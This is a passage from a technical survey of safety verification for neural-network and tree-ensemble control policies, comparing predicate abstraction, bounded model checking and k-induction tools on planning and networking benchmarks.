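In the 2022 version, the user had to supply the predicates. Mazouni and colleagues criticised the extra effort this required, but Vinzent and colleagues had already automated the choice of predicates with a CEGAR loop in a version published in 2023. The other objections from Mazouni and colleagues still apply to the 2023 version, which needs the network's weights and a formal model of the environment, and whose implementation is limited to ReLU networks.

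A policy creates a second kind of false alarm. In ordinary predicate abstraction, a path is spurious because the environment doesn't allow it. Under PPA, the environment may allow every step of the path while the network would choose a different action somewhere along it. The program checks for the two problems separately:

1. It asks an SMT solver for a real run that follows the path's actions from an initial state to a bad one, ignoring the network. If there is none, it refines with weakest preconditions, as in the tank example.
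2. If there is such a run, it evaluates the network on each state and compares the network's choices with the actions in the run. If they all agree, the run is a real counterexample.
3. At the first disagreement, it adds predicates to separate the state where the network chose differently.

For example, suppose a drone on a 10 × 10 grid must not enter row 8, and all the positions in row 7 form one group. The abstract path moves up from this group into row 8. The run from the first check reaches position (3, 7), where moving up would lead to row 8, but the network moves down. The abstraction includes the upward step only because the network moves up at another position in the group, say (6, 7). Vinzent and colleagues call (6, 7) a witness for the step.

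Concretization exclusion and witness splitting are two ways to refine the group. Concretization exclusion separates (3, 7) from every other position by adding x ≤ 2, x ≥ 4, y ≤ 6 and y ≥ 8. Witness splitting separates (3, 7) only from the witness, which has the same y, so it adds just x < 6. If the network moves down everywhere in row 7 up to x = 5, this one predicate separates all those positions from the witness, while concretization exclusion may have to remove them one at a time. In the 2023 experiments, concretization exclusion was often faster on easy problems, but witness splitting solved three problems that concretization exclusion could not.

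With either method, the program also calculates the weakest preconditions of the new predicates back along the path. For instance, if the drone had moved right to reach (3, 7), x < 6 after that move would become x < 5 before it. Without these extra predicates, the abstraction could fail to distinguish which side of the split the drone is on.

Both methods approximate the network's decision boundary with comparisons between one variable and one constant, so a slanted boundary may require many splits, just as it may require many clauses in IC3.

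### Why the loop ends

The check in step 2 examines only one real run, and another run with the same actions might be a genuine violation. Checking all such runs would require a single query containing one copy of the network for each action, which PPA is meant to avoid. Vinzent and colleagues accept the incomplete check and show that the overall loop still gives the right answer. Each refinement separates at least two states from the same group. When all variables are bounded integers, there are finitely many states, so there can be only finitely many refinements. A single refinement may fail to remove the spurious path, but later ones will either remove it or reveal a real counterexample.

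In the worst case, each state ends up in its own group. With four inputs of ten values each, that could take 9,999 refinements, and the final abstraction would be no smaller than the original system. The argument gives no guarantee for unbounded or real-valued states.

In practice, the benefit depends on stopping long before that point. In one problem with eight blocks to stack, the 2023 program proved the policy safe with 64 predicates after 32 rounds. Only seven of those rounds dealt with the network's choices. In another problem, a truck had to carry packages over a bridge with a weight limit. For one policy there, the network's choices caused 20 of the 22 rounds, probably because the program had to find the one kind of starting state from which the violation was real. Vinzent and colleagues put the limit of their tool at around 80 predicates, with some exceptions.

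Two improvements reduce the work per round. The program reuses earlier results, since if no step connects two large groups, none can connect their parts. It also counts, for each group, the predicates whose truth values differ from those required in a bad state, and explores the group with the lowest count first because it most resembles the bad states. If level 9 is bad and the predicates are x ≤ 6 and x ≥ 12, both must be false, so the group 7 to 11 has a count of 0 and the other two groups have a count of 1. This search often improved performance by orders of magnitude. It can't shorten the last round for a safe policy, because the program must explore every reachable group, but all the earlier rounds can stop at the first path to a bad state.

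### Too few predicates and too many

Vinzent and colleagues found that running time was lowest with an intermediate number of predicates. They used hand-picked predicates of the form v ≥ c and added more until every value of every variable had its own group. With few predicates, each group covers a wide range of inputs and leaves many ReLUs undetermined, so the individual queries are slow. With more predicates, the queries get easier and the policy rules out more of the steps between groups. But more predicates also create more groups, and beyond some point the growing number of groups outweighs both effects.

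In the blocks problems, each block has a position and a counter for the cost of moving it. The minimum came at 40% of the full predicate set in one problem and 56% in another. In both cases, the predicates at that point described the positions completely, ignored the costs, and were sufficient to prove the policies safe. A car-racing problem had no such division, and the program proved nothing until it had every predicate, at which point each group held a single state.

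More surprisingly, PPA could be faster than ordinary predicate abstraction in the same experiments when the predicate sets were large, even though PPA must also reason about the network. A fixed policy visits only a small part of what the environment allows, and PPA saved more time on unvisited groups of states than it spent on the network. The networks had only two hidden layers of 16 to 64 neurons, so this may not hold for larger ones.

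Vinzent, Wu and colleagues, in *Policy-Specific Abstraction Predicate Selection in Neural Policy Safety Verification* (2023), tested whether it helps to choose predicates based on the inputs that affect the network's decision. Their method changes the inputs of the witness state a little at a time, uses Marabou to find which inputs can alter the decision, and splits the group only on those. It added fewer predicates per refinement but needed more rounds, so the total number of predicates was about the same. No variant was consistently best. On nine of the 16 problems that at least one variant solved, even a random choice of inputs and split points came within the same order of magnitude as the best variant.

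This result need not contradict the tank example, where one good predicate replaced six, because the study varied only the predicates for the network's choices, and most refinements in these problems dealt with the environment. Even the random variant had to separate the right pair of states. Vinzent and colleagues suspect that their benchmarks were too small to show a difference. The results also varied so much between repeated runs that a modest improvement would have been hard to detect.

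### Impossible actions and probabilities

The first versions of PPA did not support applicability filtering, which limits the policy to possible actions. *Neural Action Policy Safety Verification* (Vinzent and Hoffmann, 2024) added it, and after several improvements PPA with the filter performed nearly as well as PPA without it.

Another extension handles probabilities, which the earlier versions replaced with nondeterministic choices. Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann (2026), in *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, check whether the probability of reaching a bad state can exceed a given limit. A single path is often too unlikely to exceed the limit, so a counterexample may need many paths whose combined probability does.

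This creates another source of false alarms. Suppose the limit is 50%, and the abstraction contains two paths to a bad state, each with a probability of 30%. Both paths start in the same group and match real runs, but one run starts in state s and the other in state t. The abstraction adds the probabilities to get 60%, but no single starting state has that chance of failure, so the program must separate s from t. The method completed its analysis on 16 of 32 test problems. For one policy that stacks four blocks, it placed the worst-case probability of a violation between 17% and 19%. In several unfinished cases, the program ran out of time or memory while analysing very large sets of paths.

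### Merging neurons instead of states

CEGAR can also simplify the network instead of the states. Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz developed this approach in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (2019). They merge neurons in a way that never lowers the network's output, so if the merged network never exceeds a limit, neither does the original. If the merged network exceeds the limit on some input, the program tries that input on the original network. If the original stays within the limit, the program splits some of the merged neurons again.

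*Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (Cohen, Elboher et al., 2022) gives a small example. A network has one input x and two hidden ReLU neurons, which receive 10x and x. The output is three times the first neuron plus four times the second, or 34x for positive inputs. The merged neuron has the larger incoming weight, 10, and the sum of the outgoing weights, 7, so the merged network computes 70x for the same inputs.

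Suppose the input lies between 20 and 21 and the output must not exceed 800. The original network reaches at most 714 and is safe. The merged network gives 1,400 at x = 20, which is a false alarm. Splitting the merged neuron restores the original network, so merging has only made verification slower.

Cohen and colleagues avoid this by adjusting the limit too. In this range, the merged output is at least 1,400 and the original output at most 714, so merging adds at least 686. The program can therefore raise the limit for the merged network from 800 to 1,486. The merged output never exceeds 1,470, which proves the original network safe without splitting anything. With this change, the program completed 2,674 queries across four sets of tests, up from 1,618, although it completed fewer on one of the networks.

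Methods that merge neurons can produce a network larger than the original. Liu, Xing and colleagues (2022), in *Abstraction and Refinement*, tested the original method on ACAS Xu, a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 hidden neurons each. In the queries it solved, the simplified networks averaged between 684 and 887 hidden neurons, two to three times as many as the originals. A main reason is that the method first splits every neuron into four, so that each copy affects the output in only one direction, and the later merging did not offset the added neurons. Liu and colleagues' method splits each neuron into at most two and can also replace a neuron with a constant. Its simplified networks averaged 210 to 271 hidden neurons.

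All these tests concern the robustness of single decisions. Merging neurons reduces neither the number of states nor the number of steps, so it can't replace PPA or k-induction for a closed loop. It could make individual queries require less computation if the merged network is smaller than the original, and PPA's single-decision queries are a natural place to try it.

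## Head-to-head tests on neural and tree policies

Given how the algorithms work, bounded search should find shallow violations and then slow down sharply, IC3 may scale poorly to large networks, and PPA should get further because each of its queries contains a single decision. The direct tests of these expectations come from Saarland University, mostly from the group that developed PPA. The group ran PPA and general-purpose model checkers on the same policies, with the same time and memory limits.

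### The test problems

Most of the tests use three small planning problems. In Blocksworld, the policy restacks four, six or eight blocks, and a state is bad if too many blocks are on the table. In the 8-puzzle, it slides eight numbered tiles around a square frame, and certain tile positions are bad. In Transport, a truck delivers packages across a bridge and must not cross with a load that is too heavy. Moving a block or a tile can fail, and each failure raises the recorded cost of moving it. "Cost-aware" policies receive these costs as inputs, and "cost-ignoring" policies do not.

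Every variable is a bounded integer, so each problem has finitely many states, but many of them are possible starting states. In Blocksworld, for example, the start condition fixes only part of the order of the blocks. Vinzent and colleagues trained three networks for each problem, with two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons each. The largest networks have 128 ReLUs, as many as the example policy in the earlier sections.

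### How deep a bounded search gets

In 2022, Vinzent and colleagues compared PPA with two simpler programs they wrote themselves. One, which lists every state the policy can reach, took less than a second per policy on a fourth problem, Racetrack, in which a car drives around a small map. It ran out of memory on all the other problems.

The other program performs BMC with an SMT solver. This is the greatest depth it had finished after 12 hours:

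| Problem | 2 × 16 neurons | 2 × 32 neurons | 2 × 64 neurons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Racetrack | 12 | 11 | 7 |
| 6 blocks, cost-aware | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| 8 blocks, cost-ignoring | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 8-puzzle, cost-ignoring | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| 8-puzzle, cost-aware | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Transport | 2 | 1 | 0 |

A depth of 0 means that the program did not finish checking even one decision. These depths are far below the 60 to 80 steps at which BMC still outperformed BDDs on circuits in 2003. They depend on the environment as well as the network. In Racetrack, which has a small state space and moves that always succeed, the search finished seven steps with the largest network. In Transport, with hidden layers of the same size, it did not finish even one step.

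The program did find some shallow violations. It found that each Racetrack policy can crash after three steps, taking 37 to 317 seconds per policy. In Transport, where a single step can lead to a bad state, it found such a step in 57 seconds for the smallest network and almost six hours for the middle one, but found none in 12 hours for the largest. A different form of bounded search in nuXmv later found a one-step violation in the largest network in 16 seconds, so the depths in the table partly reflect how basic this program was.

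### PPA against six methods in nuXmv

For the main comparison, in 2023, Vinzent and colleagues replaced their own competitors with nuXmv. They tested 27 policies, from nine variants of the three planning problems with three networks each, and left out Racetrack because simple enumeration solves it. Each run had 12 hours and 4 GB of memory. Three of the six nuXmv methods were BMC, IC3 and explicit predicate abstraction, which is ordinary predicate abstraction in a CEGAR loop. The others were:

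- simple bounded model checking (SBMC), a variant of BMC with a different encoding, which can also prove safety;
- implicit predicate abstraction, which combines k-induction with a CEGAR loop;
- cone of influence, a form of abstraction refinement that starts with some of the system's variables and adds more as needed.

PPA ran with both of its methods for separating states when the network chooses an unexpected action. The results were as follows:

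| Method | Proved safe | Found a violation | Did not finish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPA, witness splitting | 14 | 6 | 7 |
| PPA, concretization exclusion | 11 | 6 | 10 |
| SBMC | 0 | 6 | 21 |
| Cone of influence | 0 | 6 | 21 |
| BMC | 0 (cannot prove safety) | 5 | 22 |
| Implicit predicate abstraction | 0 | 1 | 26 |
| Explicit predicate abstraction | 0 | 0 | 27 |
| IC3 | 0 | 0 | 27 |

None of the nuXmv methods proved any policy safe. PPA with witness splitting proved the smallest four-block policy safe in under nine seconds, but no nuXmv method did so in 12 hours, about 5,000 times as long. PPA still had an advantage without the heuristic that explores the most suspicious groups first, proving eight policies safe and finding five violations.

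PPA also reaches its limits at sizes not far above those in this test. With witness splitting, it settled all nine policies with 2 × 16 neurons, six of those with 2 × 32 and five of those with 2 × 64. Its longest successful proof, for an 8-puzzle policy with 2 × 64 neurons, took 42,286 of the 43,200 seconds allowed.

For finding violations, the comparison is much closer. These are the times in seconds for the six unsafe policies, with PPA using witness splitting:

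| Policy | Steps to the bad state | PPA | BMC | SBMC | Cone of influence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8-puzzle, cost-ignoring, 2 × 16 | 2 | 281 | 17 | 38 | 27 |
| 8 blocks, cost-aware, 2 × 16 | 2 | 169 | 11 | 8 | 25 |
| 8-puzzle, cost-aware, 2 × 16 | 4 | 8,039 | 4,610 | 811 | 2,741 |
| Transport, 2 × 16 | 1 | 1.3 | 246 | 2,283 | 2,194 |
| Transport, 2 × 32 | 1 | 64 | 1,500 | 38,549 | 43,190 |
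| Transport, 2 × 64 | 1 | 1.4 | over 12 hours | 16 | 112 |

The best nuXmv method was 10 to 22 times as fast as PPA on the first three policies, but PPA was 11 to 189 times as fast as the best nuXmv method on the three Transport policies. By Vinzent and colleagues' own figures, PPA's lead in Transport reached two orders of magnitude only on the smallest network, although they report a lead of that size for Transport as a whole.

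All six violations lie within four steps of a starting state, so this test provides no evidence about violations at depth 10 or 20. The one violation at depth 4 took SBMC about 100 times as long as the one at depth 2 in the eight-block problem. Because the problems differ, this comparison doesn't measure how running time grows with depth, but it is consistent with the shallow depths that the 2022 program reached.

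The times also do not rise steadily with network size. SBMC needed almost 11 hours for the middle Transport network and 16 seconds for the largest. A solver can finish quickly even on a large formula if it happens to try the right case early, particularly when a violation exists. To prove safety, however, it has to exclude every case.

### How much of the gap comes from the solver

Vinzent and colleagues conclude that abstraction refinement not tailored to neural networks is infeasible for verifying neural policies. Their results support this for nuXmv as they used it. However, PPA differed from its competitors in both algorithm and solver. PPA passes most of its queries about the network to Marabou, which is designed for ReLUs, while nuXmv received the network as ordinary constraints and used a general SMT solver.

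PPA rarely finished with the general solver Z3, so the choice of solver alone makes a large difference. A fair test of the algorithms would also give IC3 and k-induction a specialised solver. The 27 failures show that nuXmv's IC3 cannot handle this encoding within these limits, but they do not show that building an invariant clause by clause works badly for learned controllers.

The form of the constraints can matter just as much. Vinzent and Hoffmann showed this in 2024 when they added applicability filtering, which restricts the policy to actions that are possible in the current state. To decide whether the policy chooses an action, the solver must check that every rival action scores lower or is impossible. Suppose a rival can happen in eight ways, each with three conditions. It is impossible if at least one condition fails in each way. Marabou accepts only disjunctions in a particular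 form, and a direct translation into that form lists all 3⁸ (6,561) combinations of failed conditions. Vinzent and Hoffmann instead wrote eight separate disjunctions, one for each way, with four alternatives: the rival scores lower, or one of the three conditions fails.

The two versions are logically equivalent. PPA settled seven of the 27 policies with the direct translation and 18 with the eight-part version and three further simplifications. The most important change was the split into separate disjunctions, which alone let PPA settle ten more policies. A similar effort on the nuXmv encoding might have improved its results too. Vinzent and colleagues wrote both that encoding and PPA, and they naturally knew more about tuning PPA. They have published their program and experiments, so nuXmv specialists could try to improve the encoding.

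The test used k-induction only inside implicit predicate abstraction. It did not include k-induction run directly on the original system, which nuXmv also supports, or auxiliary invariants, which a user can add to shorten the proof. It therefore offers almost no evidence about k-induction in the form that an engineer would probably use.

Small differences in running time are weak evidence that one tool is faster than another. Vinzent and Hoffmann ran PPA without the filter again in 2024 on the same kind of processor. One six-block policy that had taken 1,324 seconds in 2023 took 25,019 seconds, and another went from 5,934 seconds to 613. Changes to the program may explain some of this, but a tenfold gap between two tools on one policy could easily disappear in another test. The rerun also timed out on the 8-puzzle policy that had finished just within the time limit in 2023, so it proved 13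 policies safe instead of 14. This hardly affects the comparison with nuXmv, which proved none safe.

### Policies that were safe because they stopped

In the 2023 test, a policy could count as safe because it chose an impossible action and got stuck. Vinzent and Hoffmann obtained different verdicts on the same 27 networks when they used applicability filtering. Their table lists eight networks as safe, ten as unsafe and nine as undecided. They also stopped each run once it reached the goal, so that a later violation would not count, but this changed no verdicts.

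Both 8-puzzle policies that PPA had proved safe in 2023 were unsafe with the filter. The earlier proofs were correct for a controller that halts when it picks an impossible move, but they would not apply to one that takes its next-best move instead, which is how engineers often deploy such policies. In Blocksworld, no verdict changed from safe to unsafe, although PPA with the filter failed to settle some policies it had settled before.

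Jain and colleagues later reported that the 8-puzzle and Transport policies in this collection never reach their goals. Five of the six violations in the 2023 comparison come from these two problems. The evidence that bounded search can beat PPA at finding faults in a working policy therefore rests on one eight-block network. SBMC took 8 seconds on it, while PPA took 169 seconds with witness splitting but only 10 with concretization exclusion. The evidence about safety proofs is more reliable, because 12 of PPA's 14 proofs concern Blocksworld.

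### Tree policies

In 2024, Jain and colleagues repeated the comparison with tree ensembles. They trained ensembles of 5 to 30 trees per action to imitate neural policies, and discarded any that failed during simulated runs from 10,000 starting states. In PPA, they replaced Marabou with Veritas, a solver for tree ensembles.

Veritas accepts only a range for each variable, such as 3 ≤ x < 7, so it cannot directly handle a constraint like y − x = 3. Jain and colleagues encode such constraints as extra trees that penalise the action in question. Suppose an ensemble's total for any action always lies between −10 and 10. For each pair of values that breaks the constraint, they add a tree that subtracts 20 from the action's total at that pair and nothing elsewhere. The action's total there is then at most −10, so it can't exceed any other action's total, and Veritas finds a solution only where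 the constraint holds. If x and y are integers from 0 to 9, seven of the 100 pairs satisfy y − x = 3, so this takes 93 extra trees. The number of trees grows exponentially with the number of variables in the constraint, but most constraints in PPA involve only a few.

Jain and colleagues also ran PPA with two general solvers, Z3 and Gurobi, in place of Veritas. Gurobi was about as fast as Veritas on the smallest Blocksworld problems. On all other problems, Veritas was at least ten times as fast as either solver. Because the algorithm was the same in all these runs, the results are further evidence that a specialised solver can account for much of PPA's lead.

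For tree policies, the results against nuXmv were much closer than for neural policies. Jain and colleagues used the same six methods and added new problems. One was a version of Transport with an extra input that counts the packages to the left of the truck. Another, Beluga, comes from Airbus. Its policy stores arriving aircraft parts in racks until the factory needs them, and a state is bad if every rack is in use.

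PPA outperformed nuXmv in Blocksworld and mostly did so in the original Transport problem. In Beluga and the new version of Transport, the two performed about equally without applicability filtering, but with filtering, some nuXmv methods beat PPA. The best nuXmv method varied by problem, so a user would have to try several. Explicit predicate abstraction, the method most similar to PPA, ran out of memory on every policy.

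The networks' arithmetic is the likely cause of nuXmv's failure on neural policies. On the networks in this study, nuXmv succeeded only in finding violations in Transport. In Beluga and the new version of Transport, it could handle the trees but not the networks they imitated, even though the environment was the same and the trees usually made almost the same choices. The environment alone therefore cannot explain the failure. Some of nuXmv's successes with trees were probably proofs of safety, since Jain and colleagues had already removed the policies that failed in simulation.

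PPA also proved several tree policies safe, some within seconds, when it could not settle the corresponding network in 12 hours.

The study also included a problem with real-valued variables, in which a small wheeled robot called Turtlebot must not drive into a wall. Every nuXmv method ran out of time or memory, but PPA succeeded. For a safe neural policy, PPA's running time did not increase when the robot started further from the wall, because it found a small safety argument that did not depend on the distance. For an unsafe neural policy, the time grew with the distance, because PPA had to follow the robot to the collision.

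The trees trained to imitate that unsafe policy were safe. At the last step before the wall, the trees rotate, whereas the network drives forward. Jain and colleagues regard this as a coincidence of training, but a proof that these trees are safe would not hold for the network.

### Decision diagrams for tree policies

None of the six nuXmv methods in these comparisons searches with BDDs. Leaving BDDs out makes sense for neural networks, which involve heavy arithmetic, but for trees it may have excluded a strong competitor. *Safety Verification of Additive Tree Ensemble Policies via Symbolic Search* (Schubert and Höller, 2026) tests a BDD-based program on the existing tree problems with bounded integers. The program verified more policies than PPA and took less time.

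The program represents the states in which the policy chooses a given action as a BDD, called the policy region of that action. For the tank, the region for filling is levels 0 to 5 and the region for draining is levels 6 to 15. The search then repeats these steps, beginning with the set of initial states:

1. If the current set contains a bad state, report the policy as unsafe.
2. Remove any goal states, because runs end there.
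3. For each action, keep the states in its policy region and compute all their successors.
4. If the search has found no new states, report the policy as safe. Otherwise, continue with the successors.

The program computes the regions by working down through all the trees together while tracking the range of each variable. Once it has reached a leaf in every tree, the policy chooses the same action throughout the remaining box of states, so the program adds that box to that action's region. Doing this for all possible states at once can take a long time. Schubert and Höller found it works better to compute the regions only for the states that the search has reached so far.

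The method uses no abstraction or predicates and produces no false alarms, but it depends on the trees' simple conditions. A neural network could have far more boxes in which its choice stays the same, so the success with trees is weak evidence that the method would work for networks.

### Model checkers for probabilities

Vinzent and colleagues compared their 2026 extension of PPA with five probabilistic model checkers: Storm, PRISM, ePMC, Modest and PET. These tools can calculate the highest probability of a system reaching a bad state, but they have no built-in support for neural networks. Vinzent and colleagues therefore modelled the network as a separate component that computes the next action before each step of the environment. Storm, PRISM and PET do not allow real-valued variables, so the encoding for these three stores rounded neuron values as integers. Their results are therefore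 unreliable as proofs about the original network.

The five tools together solved one of the 32 test problems. Storm, using a method that stores states individually, finished a six-block problem in 180 seconds, while PPA took less than 80. Every other run exceeded 12 hours or 4 GB of memory. Vinzent and colleagues describe this as a first comparison with straightforward encodings, so, as with nuXmv, better encodings might improve the results.

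PPA completed 16 analyses. In ten, it found that the worst-case probability of failure was at least 95%, and in the other six it gave useful ranges, such as 25% to 27%. It did not complete another 16 problems, and for ten of these, all in the 8-puzzle or Transport, it established only that the probability was between 10% and 100%.

### What simple simulation finds

In another 2026 study, *Formula Neural Networks as Action Policies in Safety-Critical Planning*, Putrich, Bauerschmidt and colleagues gave PPA 24 hours and 16 GB of memory for each of 26 neural policies. Many of the problems were new, including several in which a truck may slip on icy roads, and the largest had at least 10⁴⁵ states. PPA proved four policies safe, found one unsafe and failed to settle the other 21.

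Putrich and colleagues then ran those 21 policies from randomly chosen starting states and found violations in 18 of them. Together, the two methods showed that four policies were safe and 19 were unsafe, leaving three undecided. In seven of the 26 problems, the policy failed in at least 8% of simulated runs. It is therefore worth simulating a policy before starting a long verification run, although simulation could not have proved the four policies safe.

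The study mainly aimed to test formula neural networks, in which each hidden neuron is a logical "and" or "or" of some of the previous layer's true/false values. Putrich and colleagues trained these networks to imitate the 26 neural policies and verified them with PPA and Z3. PPA settled 12 of the 26 problems when the formula networks were trained to copy the original policy's chosen action, and 16 when they were trained to copy its score for every action. One proof of safety took 43 seconds, compared with 22,528 seconds for the original network.

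The comparison somewhat favours the formula networks because, for each problem, Putrich and colleagues trained 12 versions with different settings and counted the one with the best verification result, while each neural policy had only one attempt. Formula networks that were easier to verify could also perform worse. The group with 16 settled problems reached the goal in 57% of simulated runs on average, compared with 83% for the neural policies they imitated.

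## Case studies: bounded search and k-induction on trained controllers

In the head-to-head tests, nuXmv proved none of the 27 neural policies safe, possibly in part because its solver is general-purpose. Other researchers have run bounded search and k-induction with solvers adapted to neural networks, usually on one controller at a time. Their results, published between 2015 and 2024, include a violation 51 steps deep and several proofs that hold for runs of any length.

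### Balancing a pole on a cart

The cart-pole is a standard control problem in which a cart moves left and right to balance a pole. In *Towards Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* (2015), Scheibler, Winterer and colleagues applied bounded model checking to a trained cart-pole controller. The network had two hidden layers. It received the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed, and returned the force to apply to the cart. The paper gives no neuron counts, so it is unclear how the depths below relate to the network's size.

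The physics was as much an obstacle as the network. The cart and pole follow differential equations, which Scheibler and colleagues replaced with a numerical approximation that advances 20 milliseconds at a time. Each step consists of ten smaller ones, which together took more than 400 constraints to write out. The neurons computed a smooth S-shaped function instead of a ReLU, which added exponentials to the sines and cosines already in the formula from the physics.

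Their solver, iSAT3, keeps a range of possible values for every variable and narrows these ranges. Suppose h = x + y, with x between 1 and 3, y between 4 and 10, and h between 1 and 9. Then h must be at least 5 and y at most 8. If a range becomes empty, that part of the search contains no solution. But with hundreds of linked constraints per step, iSAT3 kept recalculating the same intermediate values. Scheibler and colleagues therefore added functions that calculate the ranges for a whole step directly. This left only five important variables per step: the four parts of the state and the force.

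| Requirement | Steps | Plain encoding | With the added functions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple | 3 | 660 s | 0.4 s |
| Simple | 4 | over 900 s | 0.4 s |
| Simple | 500 | out of memory | 75 s |
| Complex | 2 | 78 s | 0.5 s |
| Complex | 10 | over 900 s | 1.7 s |

For the simple requirement, the solver works out which states the system can reach from a given range, so it mostly calculates forwards. For the complex one, it must determine whether the system can reach a particular set of states, which is much harder because it must also work backwards through the network. The published tests of the complex requirement stop at ten steps, or 0.2 seconds of balancing. Even 500 steps last only ten seconds. Rounding also widens the ranges at every operation, so for 500 steps Scheibler and colleagues raised the precision to 1,024 bits to keep the results useful. They concluded that, despite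 the speed-up, only very basic safety properties and rather small depths were feasible.

### A pendulum that falls at step 51

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation*, found a way to search many steps without copying the network for each one. Their method relies on the fact that a ReLU network is linear within each of many regions of its input space:

1. Divide the possible states into regions in which the network computes a single linear function. For the tank's neuron, these are x ≤ 5 and x > 5.
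2. Cut the set of initial states along the borders of the regions.
3. Apply the network's linear function and the environment's step to each piece. Together, the results are exactly the states that the system can reach in one step.
4. If this set contains a bad state, report a violation. Otherwise, return to step 2 with the new set.

This is closer to a BDD-based search, with polygons in place of BDDs, than to the usual form of bounded model checking. Each round starts from the set the previous round produced, so the program never redoes earlier steps. If a round produces no new states, the system is safe for runs of any length.

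Sotoudeh and Thakur compared their method with ReluPlex, an early SMT solver for ReLU networks, on three controllers. These are the greatest depths that each finished within an hour:

| Controller | Sotoudeh and Thakur's method | ReluPlex |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pendulum | 51 (violation found) | 2 |
| Quadcopter | 25 | 6 |
| Satellite | 13 | 4 |

The controller should keep the pendulum above the horizontal, but from at least one starting position the pendulum falls below it at step 51. The program took about 30 minutes to find this run. The six violations in the nuXmv comparison all occurred within four steps of the start, so the pendulum is useful evidence that a trained controller can have a fault that a shallow search misses.

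ReluPlex fell behind partly because it could not reuse work from one depth at the next. The starting sets also consisted of several separate pieces, which Sotoudeh and Thakur's method handles directly.

Much of the method's speed comes from the choice of systems. All three have only two state variables, and their environments change linearly. In two dimensions, even a fairly large network produces a manageable number of regions. On two-dimensional slices of the inputs to one of the 300-neuron ACAS Xu networks, Sotoudeh and Thakur found between 30,769 and 38,965 regions, in 10 to 13 seconds per slice. The cart-pole has four state variables and the internet controller Aurora has 30 inputs, so the two-dimensional algorithm covers neither.

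### Three controllers for computer networks

Amir and colleagues studied learned controllers that manage data and computing resources. Besides Aurora, they examined Pensieve, which chooses the resolution of each piece of a streamed video, and DeepRM, which assigns jobs to a group of computers. They chose these systems because the networks were small enough for existing verifiers and because each input has a clear meaning, which makes requirements easier to state.

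The first version of their tool, whiRL 1.0, combined bounded search with a network verifier. It found violations, but it could prove most requirements only under strong assumptions, such as that every run ends after very few steps. whiRL 2.0, published in 2021, added k-induction and used Marabou to answer the queries. The two versions gave these results:

| Requirement | whiRL 1.0 | whiRL 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
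| Aurora eventually raises its rate in excellent conditions | undecided | proved at k = 2 in a few seconds |
| Aurora eventually lowers its rate in poor conditions | undecided | proved at k = 5 in about 4.5 hours |
| Aurora never lowers its rate in excellent conditions | violated | limit found on the size of the violation |
| Pensieve raises the resolution in excellent conditions | violated | not revisited |
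| Pensieve lowers the resolution in poor conditions | undecided | proved at k = 1 in about 20 minutes, under added assumptions |
| DeepRM does not wait when all resources are free and small jobs are queued | proved | proved as part of a stronger result |
| DeepRM waits when no resources are free | violated | proved to fail in every case checked |

whiRL 2.0 alternates between bounded search and k-induction at each k because the user doesn't know in advance whether a requirement holds. It would stop at k = 4 with a counterexample for the faulty tank, and at k = 7 with a proof for the safe one. The user pays for both kinds of query until one of them succeeds.

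### How much the Aurora and Pensieve proofs cover

Aurora's network has one hidden layer of 48 ReLU neurons and a single output. A positive output raises the sending rate and a negative one lowers it. The proof at k = 2 shows that while conditions remain excellent, at least one of any two consecutive decisions raises the rate, which is a stronger guarantee than "eventually" suggests. Similarly, the proof at k = 5 shows that while conditions remain poor, at least one of any five consecutive decisions lowers the rate.

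However, the formal definition of "poor" covers only one kind of congestion, in which delays stay close to their minimum while data leaves the sender at least twice as fast as it reaches the receiver. This can happen when a network has little room to store waiting packets and drops them instead. The definition excludes networks in which packets queue up and delays grow, although Amir and colleagues mention high latency in their informal description of poor conditions. One of the two liveness results also has the encoding error that Yang and colleagues reported, so the two results are better evidence about how much computation the queries take than about Aurora's reliability.

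The formula proved for Pensieve is also narrower than its description. Pensieve receives 25 numbers, including the download times of the last eight pieces of video. Amir and colleagues assumed that each piece lasts four seconds and takes between 4 and 15 seconds to download, so video arrives no faster than the viewer watches it. They gave all eight download times the same value and tested values 0.1 seconds apart. The proof therefore does not cover a history in which downloads get slower, say from 5 seconds to 12. They also fixed the resolution of the last piece and the amount of video already stored.

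The formula requires only that some lower resolution score higher than the top one. Pensieve could satisfy it by choosing the second-highest resolution, even if the last piece had a much lower one. At k = 1, the query also does little more than check single decisions. The result is useful for a controller that whiRL 1.0 could neither prove correct nor refute, but it is weak evidence that k-induction can handle long video downloads.

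### Searching for the limit of a violation

When a requirement fails, an engineer may want to know by how much. For example, Aurora sometimes lowers its sending rate in excellent conditions, and whiRL 2.0 can search for the largest decrease using binary search. It keeps one value that the output can reach or go below and another that it cannot, and repeatedly tests the midpoint.

Suppose the output can be 0 or less but never −8 or less. The tool checks whether it can be −4 or less. If Marabou finds no such case, the tool tries −2. If Marabou finds one there, the tool tries −3, and so on until the gap between the lowest threshold known to be reachable and the highest known to be unreachable is as small as the user wants. Each query contains one copy of the network, and the search took a few seconds. Amir and colleagues call the result an invariant. It bounds the output of each decision in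 excellent conditions, and a user could add it to later queries about longer runs.

The same search can also vary the inputs. Amir and colleagues looked for the sending ratio (the rate at which data leaves the sender divided by the rate at which it arrives) above which Aurora always slows down. They then trained several new copies of Aurora to about the same average reward as the original and repeated the search. Some copies failed to slow down, but only when the highest recent ratio was at least twice the lowest. For others, failure depended on the absolute values of the ratios. Two controllers with the same score in training can behave quite differently in unfamiliar conditions, so a proof about one copy does not apply to another.

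### A scheduler that ignores its resources

whiRL 2.0's abstraction feature lets the user free certain inputs, so that they can take any value in their range. The principle is the same as in abstraction refinement, but the user chooses what to ignore, and there is no automatic loop that adds detail back in small steps. After a spurious counterexample, the tool simply returns to the original query.

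Amir and colleagues used this on DeepRM, which takes as input a queue of five jobs and the current use of 10 processors and 10 units of memory. It has six actions: start one of the five jobs, or wait. Earlier checks with whiRL 1.0 had shown that DeepRM never waits when all resources are free and the queue contains only small jobs, which seems sensible. They had also found cases, both for queues of small jobs and for queues of large ones, in which DeepRM did not wait even though no resources were free.

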